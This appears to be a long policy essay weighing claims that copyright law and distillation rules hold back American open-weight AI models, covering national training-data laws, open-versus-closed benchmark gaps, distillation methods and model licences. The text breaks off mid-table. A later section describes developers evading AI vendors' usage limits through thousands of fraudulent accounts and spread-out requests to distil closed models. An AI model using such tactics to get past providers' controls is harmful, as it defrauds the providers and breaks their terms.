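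Chinese laboratories have been open about using pirate collections. In a 2024 paper on an early vision model, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had processed about a million e-books from Anna's Archive. The library's operators have said they gave bulk access to some thirty companies, most of them Chinese. Meta also took books from this sort of library, but the two companies faced different risks of being made to pay for the data.

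The first claim is about half right for China. Chinese developers are subject to as many rules as American ones, and a few that Americans don't have, but they are much less likely to face a ruinous copyright judgment.

### Japan, Singapore and the European Union

Japan fits Zuckerberg's description better. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. This exception covers commercial training, and owners cannot opt out. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests, as it might if a developer copied a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Training a model specifically to reproduce an artist's works can also fall outside the exception.

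Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 has a similar exception for computational data analysis, which also covers commercial use. The developer needs lawful access to the works, so getting around a paywall doesn't qualify, but a website can't remove the exception through its terms of service. That gives developers a certainty they lack in the United States, where fair use depends on the judge and the facts.

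The European Union is stricter. Its 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining of works the miner can lawfully access, but owners can opt out by reserving their rights, except where the mining is for scientific research. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties apply to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained, so Meta and Moonshot have the same obligations there. Ma and Wang (2025), two Chinese copyright scholars, contrast these rules with those in China, where the transparency duties lack detail.

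European courts have reached different results. A Hamburg court let a nonprofit compile a dataset under the mining exception, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a song-lyrics case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Kangxin's *GEMA v. OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) calls it the first European ruling on generative AI training.

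| Place | May companies train on copyrighted works? | Can owners opt out? | Must developers disclose their data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Judges decide under fair use | No general right | Summary required in California |
| China | Unsettled | No general right | In court, if they deny infringement |
| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | No | No general duty |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | No | No general duty |
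| European Union | Yes, with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out | Yes | Public summary |

*Open Language Models*, a lecture given in October (Lambert, 2026), lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. Japan and Singapore have loose rules on training data, but neither has a developer on the timeline up to July 2026. The only developer from outside the United States and China is Mistral, a French company that works under the European opt-out. The comparison is crude because Japan and Singapore also have fewer large AI companies and less computing power than the United States or China. But it suggests that the law on training data is far from the main factor in producing good open models.

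An American company could also avoid American law for part of the work by collecting its data and training in Japan, where Article 30-4 would apply. It could still face American claims once it offered the model at home.

### Suing a foreign developer in the United States

American copyright law can apply to foreign developers, because a company can infringe in the United States from abroad. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a Polish broadcaster had infringed American copyright by streaming television programmes from Poland to viewers in the United States. On similar reasoning, a Chinese developer could be liable if its chatbot sent infringing passages to American users. It could also be liable for copying works onto rented American servers.

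In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company, in Los Angeles over a service that made pictures and videos of their characters. The studios could point to American users and recognisable outputs. An author whose novel was copied and used entirely inside China would have a much weaker case.

If courts treat a model's weights as copies of the works it has memorised, publishing those weights might expose more foreign training to American copyright claims. A British judge refused to treat weights as copies in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, but the Munich court in the GEMA case said that memorised lyrics inside a model were copies. If American judges took the Munich view, a rights holder could also sue the American businesses that host or run a Chinese model.

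Collecting damages from a Chinese company is much harder than suing it. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have recognised some American commercial judgments since 2017, but guidance from China's top court excludes intellectual property judgments from its general approach and lets judges refuse punitive damages that exceed the actual loss. A plaintiff would therefore look for assets in the United States. Alibaba sells cloud computing there and lists its shares in New York. A smaller laboratory that only publishes weights may have almost no assets that an American court can reach, so Zuckerberg's complaint about unequal treatment is fair for that kind of company.

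### What restricted data adds to a model

Even if Chinese developers can use more data at less risk, the second claim holds only if the extra data improves their models. Researchers can test this with an ablation, training otherwise identical models with and without some of the data and comparing the results.

Court papers from the *Kadrey* case revealed that Meta had run such tests on books from LibGen. News reports in 2025 put the improvement at around 5% on two question-answering benchmarks, and an internal message described LibGen as "essential" for reaching top scores. In court, Meta argued that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, which is no more than noise. Both findings can be true, because a large library can improve a model even if no single book in it has a noticeable effect. But Meta used pirated books for Llama, and Llama still fell behind the Chinese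 models, so a lack of books can't be the reason.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get when trained only on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. They collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, wikis and open-source code. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both named Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion.

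The model from the smaller run beat models trained on unlicensed text with a similar budget, including the first Llama, on more than half the benchmarks. It did especially well on programming and factual knowledge, but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag favours models trained on personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sports, which is rarely openly licensed.

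They also ran a tighter comparison of smaller models, each trained on the same amount of text from a different collection. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most tests, while the one trained on openly licensed text scored highest on the two tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge. Using only openly licensed text therefore made the model weaker, mainly in everyday knowledge.

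The bigger difficulty is the quantity of text. For the run on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most benchmarks. The comparison isn't fair, as Kandpal and colleagues say, because Alibaba used at least 18 times as much training data. But a developer restricted to open licences would find it hard to gather that much text. If American law required such a restriction, Zuckerberg would have a strong case.

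American law does not require developers to train only on public domain and openly licensed text. American developers routinely train on ordinary web pages and defend this as fair use, and Alsup's ruling lets them add any book they buy and scan. The Comma models show roughly what would happen if developers lost every fair use case, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the current rules.

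de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, looked more directly at books and newspapers. The Norwegian government had asked the country's National Library for evidence on how to compensate authors. The library had digitised nearly all Norwegian books and about 85% of the newspapers, and the rights holders agreed to the experiment. The researchers trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters. The main comparison was between a base collection of 40 billion words, without the protected books and newspapers, and an extended collection of 82 billion words that included them.

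Trained from scratch on the extended collection, a model scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks. The researchers also took the base model and continued its training on particular kinds of text:

| Added to the base model | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
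| Fiction only | −1.40% |

These models all trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, so the additional training may explain some of the improvement. Fiction lowered the average despite those extra steps. But it made the models' writing more varied, and the benchmarks included little that would reward good storytelling. Novelists have brought some of the best-known American lawsuits, yet newspapers helped the models much more than fiction did.

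The advantage nearly disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained on a large collection of mostly English text. They suggest that Mistral 7B may have been trained on so much text that more of it hardly helped, or that its training data may have already included similar protected material. They couldn't tell which, because Mistral had not disclosed that data. Training the models to follow instructions, with fewer than 5,000 examples, also narrowed the gap.

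The experiment probably overstates the value of protected text for a leading English-language model. Norwegian has far less text on the web than English, so a national library makes up a larger share of what exists. The models tested are also tiny by current standards, and laboratories now get much of their improvement from later stages of training, which use programming and other tasks that a computer can check. A gain of 5% or 7% on small models is still worth having, so authors' work does contribute, but the effect is modest for removing a whole class of material that American developers have been using.

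### How far behind American open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most current measure of the gap. He calculates the lag by taking an open model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and counting how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

On 3 December 2026, Chinese open models were about three months behind the best closed models, and American ones about six. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

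Raschka also worked out the lag for several earlier models on the day their weights came out:

| Model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 was two years later. American copyright law was the same then, and authors had already been suing Meta for a year. Meta may still have been taking books from pirate libraries at the time and become more careful since because of the lawsuits, but developers can now buy and scan books under a ruling that didn't exist in 2024.

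The timing doesn't fit Zuckerberg's explanation well either, because Chinese companies took the lead before any American court had ruled a developer's training unlawful. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, two months before the first American ruling on fair use in AI training. Lambert lists ten key open releases from that month to July 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

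Other measures give different gaps between open and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the real gap may be larger than Raschka's figures suggest. Closed American models still rank first, followed by Chinese open models and then American open models.

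### Why Chinese open models lead

That order is the biggest problem for Zuckerberg's argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train under the same American law as Meta, and their models are ahead of every Chinese one. The rules on training data may have held them back, but haven't stopped them from building the best models in the world. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5.1, the best American open model would have equalled Kimi K3.1 Pro without any change in the law. The United States is behind in open models mainly because the companies with the best models don't publish their weights.

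Zuckerberg could answer that the law discourages publishing models more than training them. Open weights make memorised text easier to find, and a company that loses in court can't recall them. This is a better argument than the one in his essay, and it could well influence a cautious company. But the largest known settlement came from Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. And copyright wasn't among the reasons Wang gave for keeping Meta's best technology closed.

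Commercial incentives are a more convincing explanation. A company with the best model can charge a high price for access, and it loses much of that income once competitors can run the same model. A company in fourth or fifth place gives up less by publishing its model, and may gain users who would not otherwise have tried it. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes a market in which many people still pay for the most intelligent model, while open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. In the newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

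Chinese laboratories have other reasons to publish their models. Many American and European businesses won't send confidential data to servers in China, but they can download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines. Publishing also lets other companies supply the chips to run the model, which helps a laboratory that has too few chips. The low price also attracts users. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model at 60% of the price. Price can explain why people adopt these models, but not how the laboratories made them so good.

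Computing power doesn't explain it either, since the Chinese laboratories have less of it. Zuckerberg himself credits American export controls on chips with slowing them down. Shortly after Kimi K3 came out, Interconnects wrote that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". Lambert put the model's quality down to steady work on data, algorithms, architecture, and the tools and practice environments used in training. Data is on that list, but so are several things that have nothing to do with copyright. (Distilling American models is another possible explanation, and a much-disputed one.)

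Complying also costs Meta little compared with its other spending. The company planned to spend more than $100 billion in 2026, largely on data centres and their equipment. A settlement as large as Anthropic's would be about 1% of that. If data rules are holding back some American open models, those are more likely to come from startups and universities, which can't buy and scan millions of books or survive a long lawsuit.

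A looser rule would also help closed laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which could use any newly permitted data as freely as Meta. American open models might therefore gain a little on Chinese ones without getting closer to the best closed models. If a closed laboratory used the data better, as its larger budget might allow, the gap between open and closed American models would grow.

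## How distillation works, and its permitted and forbidden forms

Zuckerberg also wants Washington to rethink its policy on distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large model, called the teacher, into a smaller student that costs less to run. Distillation techniques require different kinds of access to the teacher, so a developer can use all of them on a model whose weights it holds but only some on a rival's closed model.

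### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After the words "She poured herself a cup of", a teacher model might give "tea" a probability of 0.70, "coffee" 0.20 and "cocoa" 0.10.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. An image classifier may assign a tiny probability to a photograph of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that probability will still be far higher than the one for a carrot. A student model trained only on the label "BMW" has to learn such similarities by itself.

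The student therefore trains to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Both models convert their logits in the same way:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}} \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *v* and *z* are the teacher's and student's logits, *p* and *q* are the resulting probabilities, *i* is one token in the vocabulary, and the sums run over every token *j*. *T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more in training. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

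The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, multiplied by the square of the temperature:

$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and positive otherwise. The factor *T*² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the training signal by about that much. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the cross-entropy differs from the divergence only by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which the student can't change.

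Suppose the student gives "tea" 0.50, "coffee" 0.30 and "cocoa" 0.20. At a temperature of 1, the divergence is

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.50} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.30} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.20} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 = 0.0851$$

or about 0.085 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The training step then pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities. The push is +0.20 for "tea" and −0.10 each for "coffee" and "cocoa".

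A student that sees only the teacher's text gets a much cruder signal. If the teacher writes "tea", the pushes are +0.50 for "tea", −0.30 for "coffee" and −0.20 for "cocoa", as if "tea" were the only acceptable word. One time in ten the teacher writes "cocoa", which pushes "cocoa" by +0.80 and "tea" by −0.50. Over many samples, the pushes average out to +0.20, −0.10 and −0.10, the same as before. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, makes the general point that sampled text leads to the same objective. A closed developer that hides its model's probabilities therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

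Two small experiments by Hinton and colleagues show how much a model can learn from another model's probabilities. A large network trained to read handwritten digits made 67 errors on a test set, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one number to correct its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

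To match probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's weights or an interface that returns the probabilities. The makers of closed models rarely offer such an interface. *EvoOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling without probabilities, notes that GPT and Gemini generally return only text. The basic method also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually don't.

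### Training on answers and on reasoning

A simpler method uses only the teacher's text. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as if people had written them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats this as ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The two models can have different vocabularies and designs, and the developer needs only the paid access that any customer can buy.

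The text can include the teacher's reasoning, which many current models write out at length before they answer. A student trained on this reasoning learns from the steps that led to the answer as well as the answer itself. This matters most for mathematics and programming, where the final answer may be a single number. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on its small model, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a precedent. DeepSeek trained students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on reasoning from its model R1, and these students substantially outperformed models of the same size trained from scratch.

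Adding more examples brings diminishing returns. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 prompts with reasoning and answers from a larger Qwen model. The student solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. The company estimated from the trend that reaching 70% would take about two million prompts.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the reasoning it writes out, while makers of closed models often show customers only a summary. Customers can still ask a closed model to explain its answer step by step, but the explanation may leave out the false starts and corrections in the original reasoning.

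### Grading the student's own attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an error the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a point its training examples don't cover, which makes another error more likely. Song and Zheng cite a theoretical result on learning by imitation in which the worst-case total error grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long could have a hundred times as much error.

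On-policy distillation deals with this by having the teacher grade text that the student wrote. ("Policy" is a technical term for a model's way of choosing its next action, here the next token.) In the version that Thinking Machines uses, training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token the student chose.
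3. The grade for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and those with negative grades less likely.

In the earlier example, the student would get +0.34 for writing "tea", −0.41 for "coffee" and −0.69 for "cocoa". If it picks words according to its own probabilities, its average grade is −0.092. Dropping the minus sign gives the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. A small student trained to minimize this divergence tends to copy the teacher's most frequent outputs rather than cover everything the teacher might write.

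In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model gives its lowest scores to the tokens where the student starts to go wrong. It hardly penalises the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding tokens.

Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, also trains a model on its own attempts, but typically gives one grade for each whole attempt. On-policy distillation can take much less processor time. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in about 1,800 hours. In earlier experiments with much smaller models, Agarwal and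 colleagues found that on-policy distillation improved students about twice as much as older forms of distillation did, ranging from 1.7 times as much for translation to 2.1 times for summarising news.

Distillation doesn't work with every teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already met in training, which a higher score doesn't guarantee. Song and Zheng also report that, for a student of fixed size and training budget, improving the teacher helps only up to a point, after which it can make the student worse. That finding comes from a study of probability matching in early training, so it may not carry over to on-policy methods.

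The standard method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, so a developer usually needs the teacher's weights. According to *SODA* (2026), such methods cannot be used where developers can only buy text. Researchers have found substitutes. With *EvoOPD*, the teacher reads the student's attempts and writes diagnoses and corrections. In another method that Song and Zheng describe, a developer compares the teacher's answers with the student's, turns the differences into a list of criteria, and rewards the student for meeting them.

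| Technique | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | Probabilities of many possible next tokens | Weights, or an interface that returns probabilities |
| Training on answers | Finished text | Ordinary paid access |
| Training on reasoning | The working as well as the answer | Visible working |
| On-policy distillation | Grades for the student's own attempts | Weights or probabilities; paid access for text-only versions |

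American developers can therefore distil a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than they can distil Claude or GPT. Even if Congress declared all distillation lawful, OpenAI and Anthropic could still withhold their models' probabilities and reasoning.

### How Meta distilled Muse Glimmer

Meta owned both Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, so it could use every technique in the table. It began with probability matching. During Spark's first stage of training, Meta recorded the model's 256 highest logits for each token, out of a vocabulary of 202,048. For the first 95% of Glimmer's initial training, Meta trained it only to match these logits. This introduces a bias, because the recorded data doesn't include how Spark ranks the other 201,792 tokens. To correct for it, Meta trained Glimmer for the last 5% to predict the actual next token in the data.

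Meta then trained Glimmer in two intermediate stages. In the first, it mixed ordinary data with synthetic data, including reasoning and worked solutions. In the second, it quadrupled the length of text Glimmer could handle, to 128,000 tokens, and added examples of models carrying out long tasks with software tools. Meta dropped probability matching for the second stage because Muse Spark's logits were less reliable on long, agent-heavy material.

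Meta then fine-tuned Glimmer on a mixture of human-written and synthetic examples. It had collected records of Muse Spark's attempts at reasoning and tool use and kept only those that earned a high enough reward. It threw out any that revealed the teacher's name, so Glimmer wouldn't identify itself as Muse Spark. Next, Meta used on-policy distillation, with Muse Spark grading Glimmer's attempts, and then reinforcement learning. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, reinforcement learning consistently worked better after on-policy distillation than directly after fine-tuning.

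Meta compared the result with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test | What it measures | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | **75.5** | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | Online research | **74.6** | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | **80.0** | 68.3 | 73.3 |
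| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software | **51.2** | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| AIME 2026 | Contest mathematics | **94.7** | 89.2 | 94.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 65.9 | 58.5 | **75.6** |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Working in a command line | 51.7 | 43.4 | **60.7** |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 76.0 | 66.6 | **77.2** |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks (a rating, not a percentage) | 953 | 811 | **1141** |
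| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 83.5 | **85.7** | 84.2 |

Meta reported 24 scores for each model, excluding privacy and security. Glimmer came first on 14, Qwen on eight and Gemma on two. Qwen won three of the four image tests. Its biggest leads were in operating a computer, working in a command line and professional tasks, the kind of work Meta built Glimmer for. Gemma did best at protecting private information and resisting hidden malicious instructions, with Glimmer second and Qwen well behind.

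These scores don't measure what distillation contributed, because Meta has not published results for a Glimmer trained without it, and the Qwen team also distils its small models from larger ones. Meta reports that on-policy distillation worked better for a model of this size than reinforcement learning alone, but gives no figures. Glimmer does show that a company with a strong closed model can make a competitive small one without using a rival's outputs. A startup or university without such a model needs to use someone else's as the teacher, so Zuckerberg's claim that limits on distillation hold open models back is more plausible for them than for Meta.

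### Whose permission a developer needs

No US law or policy forbids a company from distilling its own model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Permission matters only when the teacher model belongs to someone else.

A developer can pay a model's owner for permission to distil it. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple would base its next models on Gemini, and press reports that spring said the terms let Apple distil Gemini into smaller models for its own devices. Such a licence can include much more than an ordinary customer gets, but it is expensive, and the owner of a leading model has little reason to offer one to a company that plans to publish the resulting model's weights.

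Some owners let anyone distill their models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, and said developers could use the model for distillation. Apache 2.0, the licence for Muse Glimmer and some Qwen models, places no special limit on training with a model's outputs. Meta lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses, according to a copy of the model description published by Unsloth, a company that adapts open models for home computers.

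Zuckerberg's requests on distillation and foreign models are linked because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest teacher models that American developers can distil in full. If the government restricted Chinese open models, American open developers could lose some of the best teachers legally available to them. This link would strengthen his case, but he doesn't mention it in the essay.

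Other open-weight licences have been stricter, including Meta's own. The licences for Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Llama 3, released in April 2024, did not let developers use the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model, except versions of Llama itself. In July 2024 Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1, whose largest version it promoted as a teacher for smaller models. Developers could now train any model on Llama's outputs, but if they distributed it they had to put "Llama" at the start of its name and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta kept these conditions for Llama 4 in 2025. (Its terms for Muse Spark Open have made the position uncertain again.)

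The best American models are closed, and their owners forbid rivals to distil them. People who use ChatGPT agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which forbid them to extract outputs automatically or "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They still own the output under these terms, and can publish or sell it.

OpenAI's agreement with businesses contains a similar ban, "except for a Permitted Exception". An older version, the *Business Terms*, listed the exceptions. Customers could fine-tune models that OpenAI provided, and train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they didn't distribute or sell them.

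Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit customers from accessing its service "to train competing AI models". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the clause exempts uses Anthropic has expressly approved and also prohibits customers from helping anyone else do what it forbids. Google's terms for developers who use Gemini include a similar ban on building competing models.

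The business clauses depend on whether the new model competes with the vendor's. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its own letters probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but a general-purpose model with public weights almost certainly does. The clauses therefore matter most to the developers Zuckerberg wants to help. However, the clauses bind only people who have accepted the terms. Users post ChatGPT's answers on the web, and a developer that collects web pages for training will pick up some of them without opening an account.

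These clauses are private contract terms, so easing US government policy on distillation would not by itself make American developers any freer to train on Claude's answers. Congress would have to override the contracts, or a court would have to refuse to enforce them.

Some developers also hide their identity by opening many accounts under false names, spreading requests among them so that none stands out, and routing traffic through other countries if the vendor doesn't serve their own. Besides the ban on competing models, this breaks the rules in OpenAI's consumer terms that require accurate registration details and forbid customers to get around usage limits. Lying to obtain a service may also be fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models through such accounts, and the White House's term "adversarial distillation" describes the same conduct.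 A government could punish this kind of deception and still let an American startup train on answers it bought openly under its own name. Zuckerberg's principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

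## How much developers gain by distilling rivals' models

Zuckerberg warns that the United States "will not be able to lead" if it restricts itself on distillation (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He can be right only if developers get a large part of a model's ability from a rival's outputs and couldn't get it another way. Most of the evidence comes from China, because American companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of distilling closed models on a large scale.

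### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the exchanges down by company:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
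| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic's evidence on who distilled its models is fairly specific. The company says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's distillation while it was under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic hasn't published the logs it describes, but none of the three companies had responded to the charges when TechInformed reported them.

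Anthropic gives much less evidence about the benefit. It says these laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but offers no test scores to support this.

A day later, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He guessed that each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the American open model Olmo 3 learned from about 20 billion tokens of worked examples after its initial training. Lambert concluded that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model, though he did not consider it crucial. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

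On the same assumptions, Moonshot's share is 34 to 85 billion tokens. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, that would have cost $0.7 million to $1.7 million, very little for a company training models of this size.

OpenAI earlier accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models to train R1. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, and Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article notes that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

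### The charge that Moonshot copied Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The next day, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to make K3 (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*).

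Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several researchers objected that the officials had given no proof. Even a genuine trace of Claude in a Chinese model would prove only that the model had trained on some of Claude's text. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they learned from its outputs, but this doesn't show how much the outputs improved them.

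Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in just 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xian left out Fable's first release on 9 June, which a US export-control order ended after three days. Counting from then, Moonshot had about five weeks. That is still very little time to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, but a laboratory could add some of Fable's answers to the last stages of training. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that, given the timing, Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher. Older Claude models may have influenced K3, since Anthropic's February accusation against Moonshot was about those.

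Moonshot denied the rumours on 21 July, the day before Kratsios spoke. Huang Zhenxin, head of its enterprise business, said that K3 improved mainly because of original changes to its architecture, according to Li (2026), *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (roughly, "Kimi K3 takes off, and Moonshot responds to the controversy"). Moonshot says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. This could well be true, but a model with a better architecture can still learn from Claude's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the American charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

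OpenAI was more cautious than the White House. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* that co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, had good reason to attribute K3's performance to distillation. According to Li, he attacked K3 in public but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

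In August researchers published a paper on access to closed models' reasoning traces. It included evidence that Chinese companies had used such traces to improve the models K3 and GLM-5.2. The researchers called this evidence "suggestive but inconclusive", according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*.

### What students learn in experiments

Researchers can measure the benefit directly when they control both the teacher and student models. DeepSeek did this in its January 2025 paper on R1 by training one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher.

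| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
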